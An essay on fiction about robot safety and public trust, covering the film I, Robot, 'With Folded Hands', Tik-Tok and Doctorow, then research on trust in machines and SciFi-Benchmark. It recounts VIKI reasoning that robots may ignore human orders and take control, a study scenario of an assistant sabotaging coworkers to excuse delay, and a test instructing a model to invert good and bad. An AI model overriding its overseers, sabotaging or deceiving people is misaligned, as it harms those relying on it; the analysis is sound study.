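Calvin examines Sonny at the company and learns that he has the Three Laws but can choose whether to obey them. Robertson tells her that people look to robots for protection, and that news of this one could destroy their faith in all the others and force the company into mass recalls. He asks whether a single robot is worth losing everything they have achieved. Calvin has spent her career making robots acceptable to people, and she agrees that Sonny must be destroyed.

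Like Robertson, Lanning in Asimov's "Lenny" feared that one exception could close the company, but he wanted to announce what had happened, while Robertson wants to keep it secret. Robertson's comparison would make sense if he knew that the trouble ended with Sonny. But he is about to put millions of new robots into people's homes without knowing why the company's best scientist built a robot that could disobey the Laws, or why that scientist is dead.

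Calvin is supposed to inject Sonny's brain with nanites, microscopic machines that will eat it away. She secretly injects an unused NS-5 instead. Robertson believes he has disposed of the evidence, and the launch goes ahead.

A demolition robot tears down Lanning's house while Spooner is inside, and two truckloads of NS-5s attack his car in a tunnel, but he can't prove either attack. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, nobody believes him because his reports conflict with the "axiomatic" Three Laws. Bergin decides he is unstable and takes him off duty. Kresh also reasoned from the Three Laws about the bloody footprints on Inferno, but he kept investigating. Bergin has an easier explanation, because his witness has a known grudge against robots.

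### Forty-five percent and eleven percent

Spooner's grudge against robots comes from an accident that knocked his car and another carrying a twelve-year-old girl into a river. A passing robot dived in. Spooner shouted at it to save the girl, but it saved him because it calculated that he had a 45 percent chance of survival and she had 11 percent. He says that 11 percent was more than enough for somebody's baby, and that a human being would have known that.

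The philosopher Christopher Grau (2009), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, considers two ways to understand Spooner's anger. The first is that the robot may have miscalculated. The girl had more years ahead of her than Spooner, and probably more people to miss her, so trying to save her might have been the better choice even though it was less likely to succeed. But if the robot could try to save only one of them, it should have chosen the girl only if her survival was worth more than about four times as much as his (0.45 ÷ 0.11, the ratio of their chances of survival). If Spooner had forty years left, she would have needed more than 160, so the robot chose correctly if only years are counted.

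Grau thinks it more likely that Spooner objects to the calculation itself. He compares the case with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and who stops to ask whether morality permits him to prefer his wife. Williams said that such a man has "one thought too many". The comparison is imperfect because the girl was a stranger to both Spooner and the robot. A human rescuer might also have gone to whichever car was easier to reach. But Spooner objects to the robot giving up on her because of a calculation, and he would not have minded a rescuer who tried to save her and failed.

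Asimov's crowds fear that a robot will break the First Law and turn on them, but Spooner's distrust began with a robot that kept that Law as well as it could. After a car crash, the First Law required the robot to save both Spooner and a drowning girl, and it included no rule for choosing between them. Spooner ordered the robot to save the girl, but orders fall under the Second Law, which could not make it abandon the person it was more likely to save. In Asimov's terms, the robot faced a conflict within the First Law and settled it sensibly. Proof that the Laws were unbreakable would therefore not have reassured Spooner. He also has a robotic arm as a result of the crash, so the technology he dislikes is part of his body.

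Spooner's distrust makes him a poor judge of robots. He mistakes one that is bringing its owner her inhaler for a thief. Lanning chose him anyway. In the *I, Robot Retail Pressbook*, Smith calls Spooner the perfect detective for the case because "he already wants to find something wrong." Anyone else would have assumed that the Three Laws ruled out a robot killer. Spooner keeps investigating, but he wrongly suspects Robertson, who only wants to sell robots.

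### One change, sent to every robot

The culprit is VIKI, the central computer that runs the company's headquarters. She explains herself near the end of the film, in a speech that Shapiro, in *The Zeroth Law of Robotics and the Robot Unconscious*, quotes at length. Her reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. The First Law forbids robots to let people come to harm, so robots are responsible for keeping people safe.
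2. People wage wars, poison the Earth and pursue "ever more imaginative means of self-destruction." They can't be trusted with their own survival.
3. Robots must therefore protect humanity from itself, which means that some people will have to die and everyone will have to give up some freedom.
4. People will order the robots to stop, but the First Law outranks the Second, so the robots may ignore them.

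The third step works only if VIKI takes "a human being" in the First Law to mean "humanity", as the Machines do in "The Evitable Conflict". Once a robot believes human freedom is the source of the danger, it treats every protest as another order it should refuse.

Grau calls VIKI a utilitarian, someone who judges an act by whether it produces the most happiness overall. He notes that the film never shows her forecast to be wrong, and that one of her robots says they are trying to avoid human losses during the "transition". He adds that viewers do not see the robots kill anyone as they take control. This is too generous to VIKI, because the heroes find Robertson strangled in his office, and the NS-5s in the tunnel tried to kill Spooner before the takeover began.

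VIKI can act on her conclusion because the company built every NS-5 with a permanent link to headquarters, through which it receives updates. With a single change, she makes NS-5s in cities across the country enforce a curfew, whereas Taren Capel had to alter the robots on Storm Mine 4 one at a time. If the launch triples the number of robots and people keep their old ones, two in every three robots will be on her network. The film's effects team decided that an NS-5 should be about four times as powerful as the previous model, which was roughly as strong as a person.

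The older robots have no such link and still obey the Three Laws. The company has been storing them on the dry bed of Lake Michigan, where Spooner finds NS-5s destroying them. Customers who replaced an old robot with a new one had given up a machine that VIKI could not control. Lanning also built Sonny without a link, so Robertson had nearly destroyed one of the few robots able to help.

A central link is useful because engineers can correct any fault they find in every robot overnight. When Spooner destroys VIKI with the nanites, all the NS-5s return to normal at once. But the company has nothing to protect the robots from a fault at headquarters, and it can't detect one by comparing NS-5s with each other, since they all change together.

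Customers could not have seen it either, even though they can look into the robot's chest, because its instructions come from another building. The production designer, Patrick Tatopoulos, gave the NS-5s translucent bodies because people feel that a transparent thing "cannot hide anything". Proyas says in the *I, Robot Retail Pressbook* that the designers imagined what a manufacturer would build to make families comfortable.

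Robertson and VIKI both want the suspected killing kept quiet, but for different reasons. He needs people to trust robots until they have bought them, and she needs the robots in place before anyone learns what she intends. By protecting his launch, Robertson helps VIKI get the robots she will use as an army. The public learns the truth only when the robots they have already bought order them indoors. Afterward, the authorities put all the NS-5s into storage, although the robots are working properly again. Robertson's secrecy leads to a far larger recall than an honest announcement about Sonny would probably have required.

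Sonny then admits that he killed Lanning on Lanning's orders. VIKI had been watching Lanning so closely that he could find no other way to start an investigation. Spooner lets Sonny go because a machine cannot legally commit murder, the same argument Robertson had used to close the case.

### Did the film betray Asimov?

Many of Asimov's readers disliked the film. Westfahl (2004), in *A.I.: Artificial Incompetence, or, Robots Just Don't Understand*, complains that it imposes on Asimov's world the "clichéd old Frankenstein scenario" that his robot stories were meant to replace. He also objects to the violence. Asimov's Calvin finds the hidden robot through a series of tests, whereas Spooner starts shooting robots in the head and waits for the guilty one to run. Lalami, in *I, Failed*, quotes the journalist Chris Suellentrop, who describes Asimov's book as an argument against "man's superstitious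 fear of machines." In the film, Spooner is prejudiced against robots, and he saves everybody.

Westfahl also calls the film's story an idiot plot, one that works only because everybody in it is stupid. He asks why a genius like Lanning could think of no better warning than his own death, and why VIKI, who was watching him, let him arrange it. There is no good explanation for VIKI's inaction, but Lanning's plan makes more sense. People who disbelieve a bruised detective might also have disbelieved Lanning if he had offered only a theory. A killing by a robot would be harder to explain away, although Robertson did so within about a day.

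Proyas defended the film by saying that, as Asimov often did, he had started with Laws that robots cannot break and shown robots getting around them. The A.V. Club's *Critics were wrong about the Will Smith “adaptation” of I, Robot* agrees that the film has almost nothing to do with the stories' plots but argues that it ends with an Asimovian puzzle. The reviewer asks whether a robot whose first duty is to prevent harm to people should stop them from smoking. Another essay, *I, Robot -- Movie & Asimov*, concedes that a robot rebellion is foreign to Asimov's robot books but values the film as a reply to him.

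VIKI's reasoning has precedents in Asimov's work, including the Machines and the Zeroth Law, which led Giskard to let the Earth become radioactive. io9's *How Isaac Asimov’s Non-Deadly Robots Got Lethal* adds Dors Venabili, the robot wife and bodyguard of the mathematician Hari Seldon in *Forward the Foundation* (1993). She kills a man to protect Seldon's science, which she believes humanity needs, and her brain fails soon afterward.

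Westfahl thinks the Zeroth Law counts against the film, since it led Daneel to withdraw robots from human society so that people could develop on their own. But Daneel kept much of his control by guiding history in secret.

The critics have a stronger case about VIKI's methods. Giskard's and Dors's own actions destroy them, while VIKI has no doubts. She already has a trusted robot in many homes and could have guided people as quietly as the Machines do. Instead she announces a curfew, which starts the fighting she then has to put down. A machine that took the First Law seriously, even in her version of it, should have counted the injuries from that fighting against the plan.

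Asimov's Calvin welcomes the rule of the Machines, but in the film she helps to destroy VIKI. So does Sonny, who tells the computer that he understands her logic but that it seems too heartless.

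## "With Folded Hands" and Tik-Tok: trust that outlasts the failure

Unlike the NS-5s after VIKI's curfew, the robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" can't be put into storage. The story appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947, four months after the magazine printed "Little Lost Robot" (it is also in Sam Moskowitz's anthology *Doorway Into Time*). Its robots, the humanoids, follow a single rule called the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." As Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* points out, this rule has the same basic requirements as Asimov's Three Laws, but the two writers' robots treat people very differently.

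### A free trial

Underhill sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a showroom on a lot that was vacant the week before. A humanoid greets him by name, offers his wife a free trial, and tells him it is time to discuss closing his business. The brochure shows a woman bending over a stove, then relaxing while a humanoid serves her. Underhill thinks women, who choose eighty-six percent of mechanicals sold, will find it irresistible.

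In return for permanent service, customers sign over all their property. The humanoids send a unit to every home for a free trial, which they expect will persuade most people to sign. One of Underhill's salesmen quits because his new humanoid says he no longer has to work. The bank, impressed by the humanoids' large deposit, calls in Underhill's loans. Soon humanoids stand at the bank's windows, help the police, and assist the judges and lawyers who handle his bankruptcy.

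Underhill's wife, Aurora, accepts the trial while he is out. By evening the humanoid has cleaned the house, given their daughter a music lesson, done Aurora's hair, and cooked the most elaborate dinner Underhill can remember. He orders it to leave, but it replies that it cannot go unless Aurora asks, and she is delighted with it.

At this stage, people accept the humanoids because they are convenient. The advertising is accurate, and even the duty that will ruin everyone's life is printed on the showroom window.

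### Protection without a limit

The humanoids rebuild the house with doors that only they can open and bathroom taps that only they can turn, since somebody might try to drown. They stop people from driving. They take away Underhill's tools, Aurora's sewing needles and their son's football. When Underhill bitterly suggests a set of wooden blocks, a humanoid says that wood is dangerously hard and can splinter. Aurora turns to novels, but the humanoids remove them because they describe unhappy people in dangerous situations. They take her candy because being even slightly overweight shortens life. Her daughter, Gay, may still play the violin, but she gives it up because she can never be as good as her new teachers.

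Each of the humanoids' decisions prevents some possible harm, and the Prime Directive, like the First Law, makes no exception for small risks. The robots that kept rescuing technicians at Hyper Base were only a nuisance, because people could order robots with a different First Law. Nobody can change the Prime Directive, so nothing limits the humanoids' overprotection. They still obey small orders, such as fetching a doctor, but they ignore any order that would make somebody less safe.

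Aurora's new lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, knows why nobody can change it. He invented the humanoids on the planet Wing IV, after a weapon based on his research destroyed most life there. He no longer trusted people, so he designed machines that nobody could use for war or crime. A single brain, Central, controls them all, and he built it to resist human interference. He also planned how to introduce the service with as little opposition as possible, so the free trials may have been partly his idea.

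Sledge changed his mind when a stranger crossed mountains and lava to kill him and set people free. The humanoids seized the man and operated on his brain. Afterward he lay in bed with a silly grin, whispering that he liked the humanoids. They told Sledge that many others had needed surgery, drugs or hypnosis to be happy. He toured the planet and found people sitting idle in luxury, forbidden to do science or play most active sports. He went back to rewrite the Directive. He had given himself an immunity that barred humanoids from touching him unless he asked, but it ranked below the Directive, so they overpowered him and sent him into exile.

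Nearly fifty years later, in the apartment over Underhill's garage, the two men build a device to set off nuclear fusion in the seas of Wing IV, 109 light-years away. Sledge aims it and asks whether the humanoids working across the alley have stopped, but they have not. One of them breaks the lock, disconnects the device, and explains that Central has a shield, which the humanoids developed by studying the screen the would-be assassin wore. They had known about the project all along and let Sledge finish because they will eventually need fusion power.

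Sledge collapses. His immunity applies again now that the Directive is safe, so he has to give it up before the humanoid can help him, and he does. Underhill visits him the next day and finds him cheerful, with bandages on the back of his head. The humanoids say they have removed a tumor that made him believe he had created them. Sledge remarks that whoever did design them, they're "pretty wonderful." On the drive home, a humanoid asks Underhill why he is shaking. Underhill tells it that he has just discovered he is "perfectly happy" and that it won't have to operate on him.

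People can normally respond to a dangerous product by refusing to buy it, suing the maker, demanding a ban, or asking an engineer to fix it. By the time people in Two Rivers want to do any of this, the humanoids control the shops, courts, police and the engineer, so exposure can do them little harm. The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" had to steer people in secret, but a humanoid readily admits to Underhill that others have protested.

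Many people in the story stop trusting the humanoids. Aurora ends up in tears, saying she hates them, and asks whether the family can ever get rid of them. The family took them in because they were convenient, but is now forced to keep them. An outsider would still see almost universal trust, because people who have had the operation sincerely approve of the humanoids and people like Underhill are too frightened to complain. Too much service also made the Spacers on Inferno helpless, but they could still decide to take robots out of their homes.

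### A killer with his circuits in order

In John Sladek's satirical novel *Tik-Tok* (1983), people are free to act on what they learn about a murderous robot, and many decide they like him. Tik-Tok is a household robot who writes his memoirs in a prison cell. Grayman14 (2015), in a review also titled *Tik-Tok*, notes that the robot begins with a pun on Asimov's name, "As I move".

Robots in Tik-Tok's America have "asimov circuits", which are supposed to make them follow the Three Laws. The circuits helped bring robots into people's homes, because buyers wanted a machine that had almost every human ability without being human. Every household robot has to pass a test and carry a license. Tik-Tok says the tests have become less reliable as robots have grown more complex.

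While his owners, Duane and Barbie Studebaker, are on vacation, Tik-Tok kills Geraldine Singer, a blind eight-year-old who lives nearby, and puts most of her body down the garbage disposal. A policeman named Wiggins comes looking for her and mistakes a bag of her remains for giblets. He plugs a radio into the back of Tik-Tok's neck, checks the robot's circuits against remote records, and finds his asimovs in order. Wiggins jokes that at least he knows Tik-Tok did not put the girl down the disposal. Tik-Tok plants the remains on a feverish old war veteran, then calls in an anonymous tip when the police are slow to suspect the man.

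Tik-Tok first wonders whether his circuits have a rare fault or he has outgrown them. Later he suspects they never worked in any robot. In Grayman14's summary, Tik-Tok decides they are a delusion meant to make robots believe they must not hurt people. The book's publisher Hachette UK and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Sladek, John T* both give the simpler explanation that his own circuits have gone wrong.

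The result of Wiggins's test fits slightly better with Tik-Tok's suspicion that no robot's circuits do anything. If only his had broken, the comparison should have shown a difference. But the test may be a bad one, and Tik-Tok, as a murderer, has a motive to believe that nothing restrains other robots either. Most other robots do behave as if something restrained them. On the Mississippi plantation where Tik-Tok first worked, the owner's son wrecks robots for pleasure, and they submit.

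A shared belief could explain this behavior without any working mechanism. A robot that thinks it is incapable of violence never tries it and so never discovers that it could. Its owners see it behave well for years and credit the circuits. They treat it as harmless, which reinforces what it believes about itself.

Tik-Tok's second account of the murder shows how strong such a belief might be. Geraldine came to the door and asked for a glass of water, and he says the asimovs kept him from refusing. He fetched the water, found that she had tracked mud into his clean house, and killed her. Perhaps only the circuits that protected people had failed, but he may have fetched the water simply because he had always done what people asked.

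If the Laws are only a belief, they might protect people nearly all the time, but one failure could spread. A broken circuit affects one robot, but any robot that learns the circuits are a fiction might stop feeling bound by the Laws. Robots in the novel can read, and some plan to vote for Tik-Tok, so his published confession could be more dangerous if robots read it than if the public does.

In *Roderick* (1980), Sladek had already made fun of people's certainty about robots. A priest gives Asimov's stories to Roderick, a young robot, to cure him of the "delusion" that he is a robot. Roderick points out so many inconsistencies in the Laws that the priest goes mad.

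### The public forgives him

Tik-Tok hides Geraldine's blood under a mural of three blind mice. A leading critic, Hornby Weatherfield, admires it as the work of a bloodless mind, and Tik-Tok's paintings begin to earn the Studebakers a fortune. Tik-Tok later runs a company, Clockman International, and campaigns for robot rights while committing more murders and robbing banks.

Tik-Tok's company builds an automatic fertilizer plant in the fictional country of Guanaco that pays cash for any kind of waste. Poor families take their dead there, murderers dispose of their victims, and an adult corpse brings fifty pesos. The country's ambassador calls Tik-Tok to a private meeting and denounces the plant as infamous. He then asks for more plants, because the police have found it useful for getting rid of the government's opponents.

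Tik-Tok is running for vice president with Governor Maxwell, and they are forecast to win thirty-eight states. Then a reporter shows him a photograph of himself strangling an old man over a chessboard. The police already have the video, and Tik-Tok lets them arrest him. He expects the state to dismantle him, so he confesses to everything in his memoirs, published as *I, Robot*.

The book sells very well, and people form committees to free Tik-Tok. His lawyer explains that the public thinks all politicians are crooks and feels it would be ungrateful to execute one who admits it. Some also suspect that powerful people want to silence him. The lawyer expects Tik-Tok to get off with fines, partly because he was not legally a person when he committed many of the crimes, and nobody can jail a slot machine for stealing a coin. The prosecutor and the judge belong to Maxwell's party. Maxwell dropped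 Tik-Tok after the arrest but now promises him the vice presidency if the court clears him. The novel ends the night before the trial, with Tik-Tok planning to kill Maxwell and use the country's weapons to exterminate humanity.

The reader hears about this support from a lawyer who is encouraging his client, and the court has not yet ruled. Even so, Maxwell would hardly make such an offer if he thought voters were terrified of Tik-Tok. Voters take the confession as confirming what they already believe about politicians, so it doesn't change what they think of the robots in their kitchens. Nobody in the last chapter suggests checking whether other robots' circuits work. Sladek exaggerates for comedy, but his voters trust robots out of ordinary habit, since most of them have lived with robots for years without anything going wrong.

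### One maker and one kind of robot

Cory Doctorow's story "I, Robot" (2005) imagines what a government would have to do to make certain that every robot had the Laws. In his introduction, Doctorow explains that he reread Asimov when *Wired* asked him to interview the director of the film *I, Robot*. He wondered how a society could allow only one company to make only one kind of robot, and concluded that it would have to be a police state. Wikipedia's *I, Robot (Cory Doctorow)* quotes his plan to pick apart the "totalitarian assumptions" behind classic science fiction.

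The story takes place in Toronto, in a North American superstate called UNATS that is at war with Eurasia. UNATS Robotics is the only legal robot manufacturer. According to IEET, the manufacturer's monopoly rests on intellectual property, and the Three Laws are part of its locked software. Doctorow calls the story an allegory of digital rights management, technology meant to prevent illegal copying that, in his view, also lets computers control their owners.

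Early in the story, an official from the Social Harmony agency briefs police detectives. He shows them a smuggled Eurasian video player that is a third the size of the legal one and plays twice as many formats. As many as forty percent of residents own something like it. Then he shows them a highway wreck. Teenagers had used parts from one of these players to modify their cars' brains for racing, and twenty-two people died. The government is responding with more border patrols, detector vans and the longest possible jail sentences.

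If the official's account is true, the state has a good argument, because a car that its owner can reprogram endangers everybody else on the road. But the same rules, which much of the population ignores, also deny people better machines. Compulsion keeps the approved robots in use but does not make people trust them. Detective Arturo Icaza de Arana-Goldberg works with police robots every day and loathes them. When his twelve-year-old daughter skips school, he has a robot follow her, but he knows it could not hold her because she would order it to let her go.

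Doctorow's objection would go too far if he meant that any common safety standard requires a police state. Democracies require brakes on every car, and many competing companies build cars, but some owners still neglect or tamper with the brakes, and governments accept that. To guarantee that every robot had the Laws, a state would have to control what every manufacturer, smuggler and owner does to a robot's brain. It would also have to resist making exceptions for itself, unlike the government that ordered the altered robots for Hyper Base.

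In Doctorow's story, robots from outside this system are not necessarily dangerous. Craphound's *i robot for palm* (2005), posted on his website, includes a passage in which a captured robot speaks from inside a weapon to the technicians who are taking it apart. It says it is not bound by the Three Laws but chooses not to harm humans "out of my own sense of morality." People in UNATS have no better way to check this than the voters had with Tik-Tok.

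## How people react when real machines fail

Novelists decide how the public in their stories reacts, so Sladek could have voters forgive a murderous robot and Asimov could have governments ban harmless ones. Researchers have since tested for some of these reactions in real people, and companies have had to explain real failures to regulators and the police.

### Is the fear irrational?

Asimov considered the Frankenstein complex an unreasoning fear. Lee McCauley, a robotics researcher at the University of Memphis, took much the same view in 2007. He thought public fear would be the biggest hurdle for intelligent robots, and he argued that a robot rebellion was unlikely. He also e-mailed researchers to ask whether anyone could build Asimov's remedy, the Three Laws, into a robot. His University of Memphis page, *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, reprints five of their replies.

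All five had doubts. James Kuffner of Carnegie Mellon asked how a programmer would encode "come to harm". Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College pointed out that most robots could not recognize a person, the easiest thing the Laws required of them. They would also have to predict the results of everything they might do. Blank thought that a robot capable of this would have a mind too complicated to hardwire a rule into, and that it would follow spoken rules about as well as people do.

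David Bourne, also at Carnegie Mellon, saw a problem of endless checking. A robot arm should look for people before it moves quickly, but looking is also an action whose consequences it must check, so the robot can never be certain. He also disliked the Third Law, because people make mistakes when they program machines and most robots rightly refuse a command that would damage them. Speedy's makers had a similar thought when they strengthened his Third Law. Maja Matarić of the University of Southern California said that robotics textbooks leave the Laws out, although engineers share their aims. Aaron Sloman of the University of Birmingham objected to the Laws on moral grounds. He saw no reason to hold a robot to different rules from a person if it is as intelligent and has as many friends and dependents. He found human beings much more frightening than robots, which he expected to pose little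 threat for the foreseeable future, partly because progress in AI was so hard.

McCauley wrote to people he had met or whose papers he knew, so the five replies can't be taken to represent the profession. They still raise a problem for him, because if engineers cannot build the Laws, they cannot honestly reassure the public by promising them. McCauley proposed that roboticists hold themselves to something like the Hippocratic oath, which would mean that people had to trust the engineers rather than a mechanism in the robot. Readers of "Little Lost Robot" might doubt that an oath is enough, because the engineers in that story weaken the mechanism for a government contract.

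Sloman's forecast has not held up well. Asimov imagined experts reassuring nervous laymen, but leaders of the AI industry were issuing dire warnings of their own when President Trump gathered technology leaders in September 2026 to sign an agreement to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Susan Calvin, who feared Nestor 10 more than anyone else at Hyper Base did, now seems a more typical expert than she did in 1947.

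*Freud, Frankenstein and our fear of robots* (Szollosy, 2016) offers a different explanation of the fear, one that barely depends on what robots can do. Szollosy observes that hardly anybody fears the robots in university laboratories. People fear the Terminator, which newspapers have mentioned in headlines about a hearing implant and an artificial limb. He explains this with the psychoanalytic idea of projection. People who cannot accept some part of themselves imagine it in somebody else, who then seems to threaten them with it. In his account, people in industrial societies worry that science and efficiency are making them cold and mechanical, and they also have violent impulses they would rather disown. They project both onto the robot and come to see it as a ruthless, perfectly logical killer.

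This would explain why the robots in films so often walk on two legs and carry guns, though a machine intelligence could exterminate humanity more efficiently in other ways. Szollosy argues that the monsters look like us because they are us. A simpler explanation is that actors can play them. He interprets novels and films but does not test his theory on anyone, and it is hard to think of a robot monster that would count against it. Some of the fears he lists also need no such explanation. He traces Čapek's *R.U.R.* partly to the mechanized killing of the First World War, and finds the same worries today in headlines about military robots and lost jobs. People who fear how real armies and employers will use robots are not projecting.

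Neither McCauley nor Szollosy measured how many people are afraid, though Szollosy mentions growing evidence that attitudes toward robots have become more favorable, or at least more mixed. So Asimov may have been right that people had little reason to expect a revolt, but McCauley's correspondents give them good reason to doubt anyone who sells a robot as incapable of harm.

### One bad assistant

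In "Lenny", Alfred Lanning fears that a single exception to the First Law could close U.S. Robots. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested a milder version of this fear in *The AI Double Standard* by studying whether one machine's bad behavior lowers people's opinion of other machines.

In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an assistant in an office with an important deadline. Half read about a chatbot and half about a human. In one version of the story, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software so that it can use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Its coworkers cannot do their jobs, and many of them get scolded. In the other version, the assistant downloads ordinary software and everyone keeps working. The participants then rated how likely the assistant was to behave immorally in various ways, and how likely chatbot assistants or human personal assistants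 in general were to do so.

The second experiment, with 684 people, used the same story but named the assistant Ezal, which had scored about halfway between human and machine in an earlier test of names. This time the participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher number means that participants expected worse behavior from the group.

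| Group | After the harmless download | After the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

One bad chatbot hurt the reputation of chatbots about as much as one bad human personal assistant hurt the reputation of personal assistants. But a bad AI also damaged the reputation of all AIs, while a bad human made no detectable difference to the reputation of humanity. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. The sabotage also made people less inclined to think that AIs in general deserve moral concern.

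The double standard is that reading about the sabotage changed people's opinions of AIs more than their opinions of humans. Even afterward, they expected better behavior from AIs (3.61) than from humans (4.15). They already had a low opinion of humans, and one more dishonest office worker did not change it. They had thought better of AIs, so that opinion had further to fall. U.S. Robots also has a good reputation to lose, and has made its position worse by telling customers that harm is impossible.

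Thirteen earlier experiments by Longoni and colleagues, which Manoli and colleagues summarize, support Lanning more strongly. More than 3,000 people read about wrong decisions in government welfare programs. An algorithm's mistake made people doubt other algorithms more than an official's mistake made them doubt other officials. Longoni and colleagues found that people saw algorithms as more similar to one another than humans are. Manoli and colleagues suspect that this perception also explains their own results, but they did not test it.

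People who generalize in this way are sometimes right, because copies of a program share the same faults, whereas human assistants differ in character. In the film *I, Robot*, VIKI turns every NS-5 against people at once. After a few of Waymo's driverless taxis drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, the company recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It would make less sense to conclude anything about another company's cars, let alone about chatbots, but the participants who marked down "AIs in general" generalized that far. Allen's Infernals, who keep trusting their old robots after they learn about Caliban, are more discriminating than these results suggest people would be.

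The experiments have limits. Participants read a short story about an office and answered straight away, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts or whether it changes what people buy or use. The assistant in the story also acts out of malice, which is rare in a real malfunction. Manoli and colleagues excluded about 18 percent of the people they recruited because they failed a question about what they had read, often about whether the assistant was a human or an AI.

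Research on blame is less consistent. Manoli and colleagues describe a study by Hong in which 248 people read about car accidents and blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, especially when the victim died. They also describe a study by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation for a decision that led to harm. Stuart and Kneer think that people look for a human being to hold responsible. If so, the public in "Do No Harm" may still want to hear about the robot's owners after the authorities on Kaldor put it on trial.

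### A forecaster that people drop and a guide that they follow

Two older experiments show that people's opinions about machines do not always predict what they will do with them. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published a set of studies in which people made forecasts, such as how well business students would do. Participants could tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's, usually their own. Those who had watched the model at work, and had therefore seen it make mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than a human. The researchers called this effect algorithm aversion.

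A year later, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech found something close to the opposite. A robot labeled as an emergency guide led each volunteer to a meeting room, but did it badly for half of them. Then the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and an alarm went off. The robot pointed toward an exit at the back of the building, though the volunteers had come in through a different door. All twenty-six followed the robot, including those it had just guided badly.

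The forecasters had plenty of time, could see exactly how large each error was, and had an alternative that they trusted, usually themselves. They were also choosing what to rely on for a whole series of forecasts. The volunteers in the smoke had to act once, immediately, and the robot seemed to be the only source of guidance in the hallway. Some of them may have assumed that a robot could be bad at finding a meeting room and still be able to lead them to a fire exit. Because the two teams studied such different situations, comparing their results cannot show which of these differences mattered most. The comparison does suggest that a mistake drives people away when they can calmly compare the machine with something else, and that an emergency can lead people to follow a machine even though they have just seen it fail.

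U.S. Robots worries constantly that an error will drive customers away, and hardly at all about the customers who will stay. Chris Boucher's crew on Storm Mine 4, who suspect everyone except the robots, are more like Robinette's volunteers. A faulty machine that frightens people off loses its maker money, but people who keep following it may get hurt.

### What the stories do to their audience

Asimov hoped that stories about decent robots would make people less afraid of them. Stories reach people often enough to have some influence. In two experiments, Manoli and colleagues asked participants how often they encountered AI, from 0 (never) to 5 (daily). Direct contact averaged a little over 2 in both experiments, and contact with AI in stories and other media averaged about the same.

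In 2015, Martina Mara and Markus Appel tested whether reading a story changes how people react to a humanlike robot. Before meeting the robot, some people read science fiction, while others read an information leaflet or nothing. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie. But eeriness, the feeling associated with the uncanny valley, is different from distrust. A person can find a robot pleasant to look at and still believe that it will turn on its owner.

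In a survey published in 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have persuaded them, or people who already worried about such weapons may have chosen to watch the films. Opposition to a robot that chooses its own targets is also not a Frankenstein complex, because the weapon would be doing what its makers intended.

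If stories do influence people, it matters whether the machines in them behave like real ones. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) compares both with human judgment. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, listed 824 films, series, novels and scientific books in which a robot or AI makes an important decision. The model recalled each decision, wrote a question that put the reader in the machine's place, and invented alternative answers, producing 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers. Human raters marked some of the answers as desirable or undesirable. The fictional machines' decisions matched human judgment 21.2 percent of the time. A real model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with the raters 79.4 percent of the time, and 95.8 percent when it had the best set of written rules to apply.

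For these figures, three raters judged answers to 51 questions from only six of the 824 works: *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and Nick Bostrom's nonfiction book *Superintelligence*. The main results count only the 189 answers on which all three agreed, which favors easy cases such as whether to launch a nuclear strike.

The comparison between the model with rules and the model without them is also uneven. With rules, the model had to classify answers by whether they broke the rules, while without rules it had to classify them by whether they were desirable, which is a vaguer question. In both cases it was marking somebody else's answers rather than acting in an emergency like the one on Mercury, so Gemini's good marks do not show what it would do if it controlled a robot.

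The questions also depend on what the model recalled, since nobody gave it the books or films, and it got some plots wrong. In its version of *The Terminator*, the computer Skynet attacks humanity to save the planet, whereas in the film it sees people as a threat to itself. Sermanet and colleagues reply that an invented dilemma tests a model as well as an accurate one. This is fair if the aim is to test a model, but it weakens any claim about how machines behave in science fiction. The model's familiarity with the stories also makes it hard to say how it would handle a situation that no novelist had thought of. And writers choose the moments when things go wrong, because a robot's routine good decisions would bore readers, so the average behaviour of fictional machines looks worse than it would if those decisions were included.

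Asimov's Laws did rather well. Gemini agreed with the raters 91 percent of the time when it used the original three as its rules. Sermanet and colleagues then had a model look for ethical problems in the Laws and amend them, which raised agreement to 95.8 percent, equal to the best result for any set of rules. In a hostile test, they told Gemini to reverse its ideas of good and bad, and agreement fell to 70.9 percent under the original Laws and 45 percent under the amended ones. Clarke had similar trouble when he tried to repair the Laws on paper in the 1990s, because each improvement brought new problems. The highest agreement in the hostile test was 92.3 percent, under a set of 128 rules that ran to more than 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel.

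These results partly answer McCauley's correspondents. Kuffner could not see how to encode harm, but a language model can now apply the word to a described situation, and its judgments usually match people's. Sermanet and colleagues go further. Misinterpreted instructions were the most common cause of bad decisions in their list of fictional failures, at 14.8 percent, and they conclude that this plot device does not match modern AI. Their evidence is too thin to support this conclusion. Blank had predicted that a robot able to understand the Laws would follow rules about as well as people do, and people are good at finding loopholes.

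### A false tip to the police

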